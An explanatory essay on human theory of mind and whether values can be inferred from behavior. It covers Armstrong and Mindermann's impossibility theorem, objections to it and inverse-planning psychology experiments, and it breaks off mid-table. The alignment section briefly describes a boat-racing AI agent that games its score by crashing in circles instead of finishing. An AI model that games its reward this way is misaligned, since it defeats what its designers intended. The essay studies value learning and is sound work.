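# Human theory of mind as evidence that values can be inferred from behavior

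## What people do when they read each other's wants and errors

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to oneself and others, and to use them to explain and predict actions. For example, Maya sets an alarm for six so that she can go running, but on four mornings out of five she switches it off and goes back to sleep. Most people who hear about this say that she wants to run and that going back to sleep is the error, even though an observer could see only her behavior and not the want itself.

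Psychologists study how people infer each other's wants and errors. AI safety researchers are also interested because if people can infer one another's values from behavior, a machine might learn to do the same. How strongly agreement between observers supports this idea depends on what they agree about and why.

### A want and a degree of competence

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem,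 in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that Sarah understood both that the actor wanted the banana and that he knew how to get it. They also considered a simpler explanation, which they called empathy, in which Sarah adopts the actor's purpose and picks what she would do in his place, without any view about what he knows. They acknowledged that their experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

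Usage has drifted since, and Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the vocabulary with a panel of experts in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*. They recommend "mentalizing" for the ability, and would keep "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, which is using folk-psychological knowledge and rules of thumb to think about minds. People still generally use "theory of mind" in the broad sense, for the ability itself, according to *At the heart of human communication*, a paper on how theory of mind relates to language use. But the narrow sense makes it easier to see that a theory of mind can be wrong, because folk knowledge can be false.

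When people say of Maya, "She wants to run and fails," they attribute a want to her and estimate her competence, which are also the two parts of Sarah's supposed inference. What they conclude about one depends on what they assume about the other. An observer who thinks Maya is good at getting what she wants will conclude from four lie-ins out of five that she mostly wants to sleep, but one who thinks she is hopeless at six in the morning will conclude very little about her wants from what she does then.

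Even two-year-olds seem to consider how hard it would be for someone to help when they judge a refusal. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which toddlers watched two puppets make a toy play music. One puppet succeeded on the first try, and the other needed several attempts. At first the toddlers judged the more competent puppet to be nicer. After both puppets refused to help a parent work the toy, the toddlers judged the less competent one to be nicer. Both had refused in the same way, but helping would have been easier for the more competent puppet, so only its refusal counted as unwillingness.

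Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain such results by hypothesizing that ordinary observers assume others choose what gives the most reward after costs. They add that this is an account of people's intuitive theory of action, not of how people act. They compare it with intuitive physics, which is too simple as physics but good enough for getting around a kitchen. So even solid evidence that people share an intuitive theory of one another would not show how well that theory fits the way people act.

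### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the two-part attribution into mathematical form. A reward function $R$ represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A policy $\pi$ specifies what the agent does, including what it says, in every situation. The planner $p$ turns the reward function into behavior, so it contains all of the agent's competence, errors and biases. A decomposition of the observed policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

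Maya's policy has more than one decomposition. Suppose she wakes fresh on one morning in five and tired on the other four. The invented numbers below show how two quite different women could behave the same way.

| | Reward for running | Reward for staying in bed | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed Maya | 10 every morning | 6 every morning | Counts the comfort of the bed double when tired |
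| Choosy Maya | 10 when fresh, 4 when tired | 6 every morning | Takes whichever is worth more |

On a tired morning, staying in bed feels worth 12 to weak-willed Maya and running feels worth 10, so she stays in bed. Choosy Maya values staying in bed at 6 and running at 4, so she stays in bed too. On a fresh morning, both go running. Both also set an alarm the night before. Weak-willed Maya sets it because she means to run every day. Choosy Maya sets it because she can't tell in the evening how tired she will be when she wakes, and switching off an alarm takes almost no effort.

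Asking Maya would not settle the matter. Suppose she says at breakfast that she should have gone. Speech is part of the policy, so a decomposition has to account for this remark too, and both can. She might be weak-willed and sorry that she didn't go, or she might be choosy and say this because she has noticed that people think well of those who are sorry about such things.

Most readers will find choosy Maya's breakfast remark a little contrived. Anyone who prefers the weak-willed reading is relying on a further premise, perhaps that a plan made on a calm evening shows a person's wants better than what she does half asleep, or that people who express regret usually feel it. These premises are sensible, but nobody learned them from Maya's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption. It concerns what people want or what counts as rational, and it selects among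 decompositions in a way that no observation of behavior can. They compare the problem to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, and they prove that without such assumptions, even complete knowledge of a policy does not determine the reward function.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in psychology. A person may put up with an action for the sake of its outcome, enjoy the action itself, or both, and the behavior may look the same. They suggest that observers assume by default that people put up with actions for the sake of their outcomes, and drop this assumption only when it fails to explain what they see.

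### Four things that "people understand each other" can mean

The claim that people are good at reading one another runs together several claims that need different evidence.

Consensus is the agreement between observers about the same person. Kenny (2021) measures it as the share of all variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people being rated. The share would be 1 if observers agreed completely about each person. For personality traits, it is about .20 among strangers and about .40 after long acquaintance. In Kenny's model, all of the .20 comes from stereotypes the observers share, and all of the .40 comes from the personality of the person being rated. These ratings are of traits such as extraversion, so they apply only loosely to how people read each other's wants. Still, they show that agreement is well short of complete and can have different causes at different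 stages of an acquaintance.

Self–other agreement is agreement between an observer and the person observed. Kenny (2021), on a companion page, reports that it averaged .21 in his and Tessa West's meta-analysis of 24 studies with 2,992 participants, compared with .27 for consensus, or agreement among observers. Researchers in this field have traditionally used self-descriptions as the standard for accuracy. Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human (2021) used this standard in *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments*, which pooled 497,780 judgments of 3,847 people, and found that judgments matched people's self-reports better where observers agreed more.

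It is unclear how much such a match proves, because it could have sources other than insight. Kenny mentions Daryl Bem's proposal that people learn what they are like by watching their own behavior, much as others do. If that is right, Maya and her sister are two observers with the same evidence and probably the same habits of interpretation. Kenny also cites William Swann's work on how actively people try to get others to see them as they see themselves.

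Predictive accuracy is how well an attribution forecasts what the person does next. It can be higher for peers' attributions than for the person's own, even when self–other agreement is low. *Person Perception and Personality Pathology*, by Oltmanns and Turkheimer, describes a study of about 2,000 military recruits who began as strangers and trained together for six weeks. Each recruit then named the group members who showed particular features of personality disorders, and described himself or herself on the same items. Self-descriptions and peers' descriptions correlated only between .21 and .30, but the peers' reports generally predicted who would be discharged early better than the recruits' own did.

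Identification requires more than any of these. A person's wants are identified when the evidence and assumptions together leave only one answer about what those wants are, and the assumptions are correct.

Maya's case can satisfy the other three without satisfying this one. Suppose her sister and her flatmate both say that she wants to run but cannot get herself out of bed, which is consensus, and Maya says so too, which is self–other agreement. Her sister also correctly forecasts that next week Maya will go back to sleep whenever she wakes up tired, but will get up if her sister is at the door in running shoes. (In Kenny's glossary, accuracy about how someone will behave in the forecaster's own company is called "circumscribed accuracy".) But choosy Maya would have done the same. She goes back to sleep when tired because she prefers to, and she gets up for her sister because she would rather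 run tired than leave her on the doorstep. The correct forecasts therefore favor neither reading.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares this with physics, where the relative probability of two theories doesn't matter in practice if they will always agree on every observation, since either will do for making predictions. The post calls sets of preferences "prediction-identical" when they agree in this way. But people want to do more with preferences than predict. Suppose that the sister buys a very loud alarm clock and puts it on the far side of the room, so that Maya now runs every day. Weak-willed Maya gains 4 points on each of the four tired mornings, which makes 16 over the five mornings. Choosy Maya loses 2 each time, or 8 in all. The sister can't tell from Maya's record so far whether her present is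 a kindness or a nuisance.

The rival explanation to identification is convention, in which observers agree because they share a way of reading people, even though another way would have fitted the behavior equally well. Drivers in one country all keep to the left, but their agreement is no evidence that the left is the correct side. Perhaps Maya, her sister and her flatmate agree because all three grew up among people who treat early rising as a virtue and lying in as a lapse. Such a convention need not be arbitrary. It lets people make plans together and hold each other to promises, and it may predict behavior very well. But the fact that everyone reads Maya the same way doesn't show that they are right about what she wants.

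### What depends on it for AI

A designer who writes a reward function by hand often gets it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI agent trained to maximize its score never finished the course, because it found it could score highly by crashing round in circles. One remedy is to have the machine work out the reward function from what people do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Copying the behavior would be simpler, but it would reproduce people's errors and help little when the machine has to do better than people or act in surroundings where nobody has shown it what to do.

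A system that learns wants from behavior has to assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the usual assumption of the time, "noisy rationality", on which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely and mistakes are random slips. Maya stays in bed four times for every time she runs, so the system would infer that she values staying in bed more than running by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Another month of the same mornings would only make this estimate more certain. If Maya is weak-willed, the system has mistaken a regular failing for a preference, and an assistant built on it might stop setting her alarm. Random slips cancel out over time, but human errors are often systematic, and a system with no other way to account for systematic errors will treat them as wants.

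Correcting for weakness of will carries the opposite risk. A system that treated every lie-in as a failure of planning would get Maya out of bed for her own good even when she had chosen to stay there, and could justify overruling almost any choice anyone made. Either the designer must specify or the system must learn which departures from which goals count as errors. Human observers appear to make this distinction without effort, so their practice is an obvious place to look for the missing assumptions, and it raises three questions.

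The most basic question is whether shared assumptions exist at all. Armstrong and Mindermann think they must, because people's judgments about each other's preferences and irrationality often correlate, and behavior alone could not have produced that correlation. The next question is whether a machine could learn these assumptions, if they exist. People might apply them reliably without being able to state them. A machine would then have to learn them from examples of human judgment, and it could match those examples but misjudge a case unlike any of them.

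Whether the assumptions are correct is even harder to test. Premack and Woodruff's standard for accuracy in a chimpanzee's inferences was that the animal should make them on the same occasions as "we do". This standard is workable for a chimpanzee but empty for human observers, who would meet it whatever they said about Maya, as long as they all said the same thing.

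## The argument from agreement and the theorem behind it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people share assumptions by combining the everyday observation that people tend to agree about each other's wants and mistakes with a theorem showing how little can be inferred from behavior alone.

### Any want fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows Maya's whole policy and how the world responds to each action. She can therefore predict what Maya will do in any situation, and has nothing left to learn by watching. Her only task is to find the planner and reward function that Maya really has, among all the pairs for which $p(R) = \pi$.

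Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$, so the policy alone rules out no reward function. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that turns every reward function into $\pi$. Suppose someone claims that all Maya wants is to learn Portuguese. The claim fits everything she does if her planner makes her set an alarm and run one morning in five, whatever she wants.

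The authors call the proof trivial. The definition of a planner has to allow every kind of incompetence, including a planner that ignores its input. A reader may feel cheated by such a planner, but ruling it out would already be an assumption about Maya.

The theorem matters most to anyone who has to act on Maya's behalf. The regret of a policy is the gap between the value it achieves and the best value achievable, as measured by the true reward function. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have on any reward function:

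$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

This follows from a symmetry. If $R$ is a possible reward function, then so is $-R$, and the best outcome under one is the worst under the other. A policy's regret on $R$ and its regret on $-R$ always add up to the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them must be at least half that difference. The machine therefore cannot guarantee a regret below half while both reward functions remain possible.

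Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. An anonymous reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought this part was hardly new, since a planner distorts a reward function much as corruption does. The reviewer advised them to emphasize their other claim, that simplicity does not help.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

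Infinitely many rules fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but almost everyone continues it with 10. A preference for simple hypotheses usually resolves this kind of ambiguity, and it might do so here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured. The Portuguese theory does badly on this measure because the Portuguese makes the program longer without explaining anything.

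Other absurd theories do very well, however. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$ combines a planner that produces $\pi$ from any reward function with a reward of zero for everything. Maya wants nothing and goes through the motions.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$ combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for anything else. At every moment Maya wants exactly what she is doing, and she never makes a mistake.
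- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ combines a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does. Maya hates everything she does and unfailingly picks the worst option.

All three degenerate pairs reproduce her behavior exactly, and they are simple because each consists of her policy and almost nothing else. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit her behavior. One brief instruction applies the planner to the reward function to produce her policy, and another turns that policy into one of the three degenerate pairs. If these instructions add at most $c$ symbols, then each degenerate pair has a program at most $c$ symbols longer than the shortest one for any pair that fits.

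A related trick turns any pair into its opposite. For a planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. So if Maya in fact wants certain things and pursues them fairly well, another pair produces the same behavior, and in it she wants the reverse of all those things and pursues the reverse fairly badly. The program for this pair is the original with two minus signs added.

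The first theorem is true without qualification, and so is the claim that these pairs fit the behavior. But the claims about simplicity hold only in programming languages that can express operations such as flipping a sign in a few symbols. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol name and every other pair is enormously long, and no agreed definition of a reasonable language excludes it.

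Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal support for their conjecture that the pair people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that an acceptable pair has to state the size of every bias. They cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Anyone who calls this an error also has to say how large it is, for whom, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable pair must also settle questions on which people contradict themselves. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it was rational to choose in a well-known puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple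 procedure that extracts wants from behavior. The reviewer who had cared little for the regret bound at first called the complexity assumption unjustified, but later found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts the constructions but denies that they show which pair is simplest. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so any program for the pair has to generate the policy. Perhaps the shortest way to generate Maya's behavior is to write down her wants, write down her planner, and apply one to the other. The true pair would then be the simplest, and each degenerate pair would be a few symbols longer because it would contain the true pair. This is compatible with the proof that degenerate pairs lie within $c$ symbols of the minimum, and the informal arguments don't exclude it either. They show that the acceptable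 pair is complex, but Maya's behavior is complex too, and they don't show that the pair is more complex than the behavior.

Kokotajlo adds a parallel with physics, where laws applied to initial conditions yield the history of the universe. One could build degenerate pairs there too, such as a "law" that yields the whole history from any initial conditions. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

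Armstrong's main reply is that an acceptable pair contains information about biases that the degenerate pairs lack. An acceptable pair determines how far Maya falls short of her wants in every situation. Weak-willed Maya loses 4 points on each tired morning and nothing on fresh ones. In the degenerate pairs the shortfall is the same everywhere, either zero or as large as possible. Armstrong compares the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and the other into the same picture and a second, intricate one. The second file has to be larger unless the second picture follows easily from the first. Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question, since on his hypothesis the second picture does follow easily from the first. Armstrong granted that it might, but he argued that if it did, someone would probably have found an easy way to derive it by now. That is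 some evidence against Kokotajlo's hypothesis, though the conjecture remains unproved.

The sign reversal is a harder problem for Kokotajlo, because it would apply even if the true pair were far simpler than the degenerate ones. One of his two answers is that similar complexity is not equal complexity. This is fair, because under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. But he would have to show that the wrong pair is the more complex one. The instruction "take the lowest" is as short as "take the highest", and a table of rewards is about as long with every sign flipped.

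His other answer is that the argument would apply to any scientific theory, since each has a twin in which two reversals cancel out, and yet simplicity serves scientists well. Physics does have such twins. If physicists called electrons positive and protons negative, every prediction would still hold. The choice doesn't matter to physicists because they use the theory whole. But someone who wants to help Maya discards the planner, since it contains her errors, and pursues the reward function alone. The sign of that function then determines whether he gets her out running or keeps her in bed. Armstrong similarly says that physicists' work corresponds to finding out Maya's policy, and that dividing the policy into wants and errors is a further step.

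Kokotajlo doesn't believe his own hypothesis. He suspects that simplicity is insufficient after all, partly because the simplest account of a human brain may not divide into a planner and a reward function in the first place. He thinks a prior that also favors fast programs might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered such measures, including

$$Kt(p,R)=\min_{\alpha_p,\alpha_R}\big[\,l(\alpha_p)+l(\alpha_R)+\log t\,\big]$$

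which adds the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward function to the logarithm of the time they take to run together. The planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself, so its pair remains cheap. The other two degenerate pairs remain cheap as well if a planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Kokotajlo's reply is again that the true pair might be cheaper still.

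He also gives an example in which simplicity does seem to guide ordinary judgment. Someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, does so conspicuously, and chooses charities that do no good. Observers can defend the claim with a string of special explanations, or conclude that this person mainly wants to be thought caring. Those who draw the cynical conclusion may be using something like Occam's razor. A shared preference for simple explanations could therefore produce some of the agreement between observers, but the sign reversal suggests that it could not produce all of it.

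### Three observers watch Maya

Maya's mornings show what this means for someone who starts with a view and then collects evidence. The table adds two decompositions to the weak-willed and choosy ones. Perverse Maya is weak-willed Maya with the signs reversed, and clockwork Maya is the degenerate pair with no wants.

| | Reward for running | Reward for staying in bed | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
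| Weak-willed Maya | 10 | 6 | Counts the bed double when tired, then takes the higher value |
| Choosy Maya | 10 when fresh, 4 when tired | 6 | Takes the higher value |
| Perverse Maya | −10 | −6 | Counts the bed double when tired, then takes the lower value |
| Clockwork Maya | 0 | 0 | Runs when fresh and stays in bed when tired, whatever the rewards |

On a tired morning, perverse Maya scores staying in bed at −12 and running at −10, and she stays in bed because it is worse. On a fresh morning, she scores staying in bed at −6 and running at −10, so she runs. All four therefore make the same choice on any given morning.

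Suppose that three observers ask whether Maya wants to run even on the mornings when she doesn't. Only weak-willed Maya does. Before watching, the observers give this reading probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20, and divide the remainder among the other three. Every reading gives a probability of 1 to what they then see, so after $n$ mornings Bayes' rule gives the first observer

$$\frac{1^n \times 0.80}{1^n \times 0.80 + 1^n \times 0.20} = 0.80$$

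The other two likewise stay at 0.75 and 0.20, whether they watch for a week or for thirty years.

The observers do learn what Maya does. Suppose one of them had suspected that she runs at random with probability 0.2 each morning, however she feels. For one fresh morning with a run and four tired ones without, that theory gives a probability of $0.2 \times 0.8^4$, or about 0.08, while the readings in the table give a probability of 1. After twenty mornings in this pattern, the odds against the theory are about 22,000 to one, so observers who had disagreed about it would soon agree. The first two observers also agree that Maya wants to run, but they already agreed on that before she set any alarms.

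Real observers know only part of a policy, and new behavior can change their opinions about what someone wants. Suppose Maya buys an alarm clock that nobody can switch off. Weak-willed Maya would buy it because it gets her out on tired mornings. An ordinary choosy Maya would not, but a choosy Maya who wanted to please her sister might. Suppose also that the third observer had given these three possibilities probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, ignoring the perverse and clockwork readings. The purchase rules out the second possibility, so her probability that Maya wants to run rises to 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.

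The purchase only ruled out a reading that failed to predict it. The odds between the two remaining readings are still two to one, as they were at the start, so she has not seen what Maya wants, even if it looks as though she has. Her estimate moved so far because she had always thought it unlikely that anyone would buy such a clock to please a sister. Had she given that motive 0.70 and the ordinary choosy reading 0.10, she would have ended at about 0.22. This may be why the theorem seems wrong to many people. They do change their minds about what someone wants by watching her, and they are so used to judging which motives are far-fetched that they don't notice doing it.

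### What Maya's words add

Maya's words are behavior too, and what an observer learns from them depends on whether she thinks Maya is sincere. *Learning and manipulating learning* contains a puzzle about a machine that doesn't know whether humans prefer cake or death. It asks a guard who either always tells the truth or always lies, and the guard says cake. His answer rules out two of the four possibilities: that he is truthful and humans prefer death, and that he is a liar and humans prefer cake. The machine has learned something, but it still doesn't know whether to bring cake.

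Maya's statement "I want to run every morning" works in the same way. Let $w$ be an observer's probability that this is true, and $s$ the probability that Maya is sincere, where an insincere Maya says the opposite of the truth. If the two are independent, then after hearing her the observer should believe her with probability

$$\frac{sw}{sw + (1-s)(1-w)}$$

The same sentence can persuade the third observer, leave her view unchanged or convince her of the contrary, depending on the sincerity value. She starts at $w = 0.20$. A sincerity of 0.9 raises $w$ to about 0.69, 0.5 leaves it at 0.20, and 0.1 lowers it to about 0.03.

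She can check what Maya says about the weather by looking out of the window, but she can't check what Maya says about her wants without already knowing them. Assuming that someone who is honest about the weather is also honest about herself is sensible, but it is still an assumption, and Maya can't remove the need for it by adding that she means what she says. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* accordingly lists truthful description among the normative assumptions, with emotion and regret. It treats them as ways to learn about the small mental models people use to judge their own situations. Regret is particularly useful because it indicates a gap between what someone's model led her to expect and what happened.

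Armstrong and Mindermann sketch how evidence from inside a person's head, which goes beyond the policy, might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one very unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his manner that he has the unlikely hand. Her call fits both explanations, although the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But this works only if the variable labeled "cards" really represents cards, and nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain. Observers could watch a human Alice play when she knew what Bob held, but Armstrong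 and Mindermann point out that the observers would then already be relying on many normative assumptions.

### From agreement to shared assumptions

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their judgments often correlate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must be using shared priors, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation.

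How much the correlation proves depends on what people agree about. To agree that a woman eating soup wants soup, two observers need only assume that people want whatever they do. That assumption leaves no room for mistakes, since it also implies that Maya wants to stay in bed. Agreement about errors is stronger evidence, because to call Maya's lie-ins a failing, her sister and her flatmate must both discount what she does on four mornings out of five, and in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann do not measure this kind of agreement.

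Observers also talk to each other. If the flatmate formed her opinion by asking the sister, their agreement reflects only one judgment, and the only assumption they share may be that the sister's opinion is reliable. The argument is much stronger when strangers judge the same person separately.

The phrase "not learned from observation" should also be read narrowly, because the theorem only rules out inferring wants from behavior with no premises at all. A small premise may be enough. For example, a child who begins by trusting what adults tell her could learn from them that people who oversleep usually meant to get up. We would ordinarily say she learned this by observation, though she could not have learned it without that trust. So people must start with some premise, but the theorem doesn't determine how much they start with and how much they learn later.

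Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, attributes the agreement to empathy machinery that evolution has given everyone. He has also described this machinery as two modules. An empathy module $E$ takes a person's behavior and returns an estimate of her preferences, and a prediction module $P$ uses that estimate to forecast what she will do. Let $h_K$ be the history of Maya's behavior, and $\check{h}_K$ the same history as she knows it from inside, with her deliberations included. With $H$ for her sister, $J$ for her flatmate and $K$ for Maya herself, Armstrong's proposal is that

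$$E_H(h_K) \approx E_J(h_K) \approx E_K(\check{h}_K)$$

The sister and the flatmate agree because evolution has given people much the same module. Maya agrees with them because she applies her version of it to herself. The forecasts come true because $E$ and $P$ evolved together.

This explains everything that makes people doubt the theorem, though Armstrong offers it as an interpretation, without experiments. The explanation would work equally well if $E$ gave the wrong answers. If people had a module $E'$ that returned the opposite of what $E$ returns, and a module $P'$ that expected everyone to act against their own preferences, their forecasts would be identical to ours. Maya, her sister and her flatmate would all agree that she detests running and is bad at avoiding what she detests. Nobody thinks people are like this, but agreement and successful forecasts can't be the reason for rejecting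 that idea.

A commenter called Veedrac raised a related objection, that Armstrong had shown that simplicity cannot distinguish between two formulas, but had not shown the same for two physical people, one competently pursuing a good outcome and the other incompetently pursuing a bad one. Armstrong replied that having preferences is an interpretation, not a fact about the world, and that the competent person seems simpler only because we have the empathy machinery. "Thor is angry" likewise seems a simple explanation of thunder, but to anyone without that machinery it would be far more complex than electromagnetism.

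Armstrong recommends trusting the theory of mind modules when people are judging people, but elsewhere he describes their limits. They work well only in typical situations, and he expects them to fail for humans who have radically modified themselves or merged with machines. They also differ somewhat between people and between cultures, and they can't help an AI until somebody builds them into it. He gives the example of a programmer who trains a system to detect clickbait, and who chooses the training examples by using his own modules to decide which articles people will click on but not really want to read. Armstrong expects such a system to do poorly on new kinds of cases. He compares this to chess, where masters did not find it easy to write chess programs and the programs did not carry over to other games.

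### Short, learnable and correct

Even if people do share assumptions, the assumptions may not be few or brief. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* argues that they can be short, although the conjecture about complexity might suggest that they are enormous, since an acceptable pair contains so much detail about biases. A procedure for finding a reward function can be much shorter than the reward function, provided that the detail is already in the agent, just as "Look up the number under her name" is a short instruction however thick the telephone directory is. The post gives a toy procedure that succeeds with artificial agents but would return zero if someone ran it on a human brain. A procedure for humans could include a good deal about how humans work, and there is no reason in advance to think that it must be as long as its output. Nobody has yet written the necessary assumptions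 down.

Whether a machine could learn these assumptions is a separate question, and here the agreement between people is encouraging. *Figuring out what Alice wants* describes learning values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already make the necessary assumptions and mostly make the same ones. A designer could then extract them from people instead of deriving them from first principles. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns inferring Maya's wants from her behavior. What her sister would say about those wants is itself behavior, so a machine can learn to predict it and check its predictions.

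People also value much more than their actions show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes filling this gap by inferring values from other values. He argues that human values have a rational structure in which some generate others, and that Bayesian models of theory of mind can use this structure. If Maya wants to climb mountains with her daughter in ten years and believes that running will keep her fit, she has a reason to want to run. This favors the weak-willed reading without relying on how she spends her mornings. But an observer must first establish that she wants to climb, and the method itself assumes that people's wants are rationally connected. Reversing every value at once would also leave the connections intact, since a Maya who dreaded the climbs would have the same reason to dread running.

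None of this shows whether the assumptions are correct. Suppose everyone in one town resembles the first observer and puts the probability that Maya wants to run at 0.80, while everyone in another town resembles the third and puts it at 0.20. People within each town agree perfectly, so the argument from agreement shows equally well for both that the inhabitants of each town share assumptions, even though the two towns favor opposite answers.

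## Models of how observers infer wants from actions

If people share assumptions that separate wants from errors, researchers should be able to write some of them down and test whether they predict what observers say. Psychologists have done this for very simple situations, such as a puppet choosing between two snacks or a student walking between food trucks. Their leading proposal is inverse planning, in which observers assume that a person chooses fairly sensibly and infer which wants and beliefs would have led her to do what she did.

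### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare the observer's task to vision. A graphics program works out what image a scene would produce, while the visual system has to work out the scene from the image. Similarly, planning leads from wants to actions, and an observer has to infer the wants from the actions. They call this reverse problem "ill-posed" and think that solving it takes strong prior knowledge about what goes on in other people's minds. Eight years before Armstrong and Mindermann published their theorem, these psychologists already assumed that observers rely on prior knowledge, and they wanted to find out what it was.

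In the usual model, a person who performs action $a$ to reach outcome $s$ gets a utility equal to the reward of the outcome minus the cost of the action:

$$U(a,s) = R(s) - C(a)$$

She usually picks the action with the highest utility, but not always. The probability of each action is

$$P(a \mid R,C) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

where the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably she chooses. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to picking the best action every time. The observer then runs this backward with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of the action under each set of rewards and costs by how plausible those rewards and costs were to begin with:

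$$P(R,C \mid a) \propto P(a \mid R,C)\,P(R,C)$$

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, $U$ is the reward function and the choice rule is the planner. This choice rule is the same noisy rationality that they found in inverse reinforcement learning, where it was an assumption about how people behave. Here it is a hypothesis about what observers assume.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched circles, described to them as intelligent aliens, move through mazes containing three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the shortest paths to goals A and B both led around a solid wall, so viewers who saw an alien go around it rated A and B about equally likely. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When an alien passed up the gap and went around, viewers rated B much lower, because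 an alien heading for B would have gone through. The model's ratings differed between the two kinds of maze in the same way.

The same paper shows that what an observer infers depends heavily on which wants the observer considers. Suppose a woman walking down the street pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. The simplest version of the model gives her one fixed goal, so it can only explain the turn as noise, which implies that her $\beta$ is low. A second version lets goals change, so she may have changed her mind. A third allows for errands along the way, so she may have just mailed a letter and been hurrying to her next appointment. All three versions can account for what she did, but she is erratic in the first, fickle in the second and efficient in the third. In the maze experiment, the version with changing goals matched the viewers' judgments best. This result is evidence only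 about what viewers expect of agents, because the circles they watched had no goals.

### A puppet, two snacks and a tall box

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I’d do anything for a cookie (but I won’t do that)*, tested the naive utility calculus, the idea that observers expect others to weigh rewards against costs, on five- and six-year-olds with a puppet called Ernie. The experimenter showed each child that Ernie could climb a short box easily, but that climbing a tall one left him out of breath. With crackers and cookies both on the short box, Ernie took the crackers. With the crackers moved to the tall box, he took the cookies. (The snacks in the experiment were paper pictures of a banana and a slice of watermelon, but the researchers call them crackers and cookies in their 2016 review.)

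Ernie took each snack once, so a child who judged only by his choices would say he liked them equally. But 12 of the 16 children said he liked the crackers more. In a control condition, the snack changed places without becoming harder to reach, and only 7 of 16 children picked the corresponding snack, about what guessing would produce.

An example with invented numbers shows why the majority's answer makes sense. Suppose that getting a snack from the short box takes Ernie 1 unit of effort and getting one from the tall box takes 3, and let $d$ be how much more he likes crackers than cookies, in the same units. If he always maximizes his utility, his first choice means that he likes crackers more, so $d$ is above 0. His second choice means that he doesn't prefer them enough to make the extra 2 units of effort worthwhile, so $d$ is below 2.

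An observer can draw only a weaker conclusion when the chooser is noisy. Suppose $\beta = 2.5$ and a child initially thinks that liking gaps of 0, 1 and 2 are equally probable.

| Liking gap $d$ | Chance of taking the crackers when both cost 1 | Chance of taking the cookies when crackers cost 3 | Chance of both choices | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
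| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

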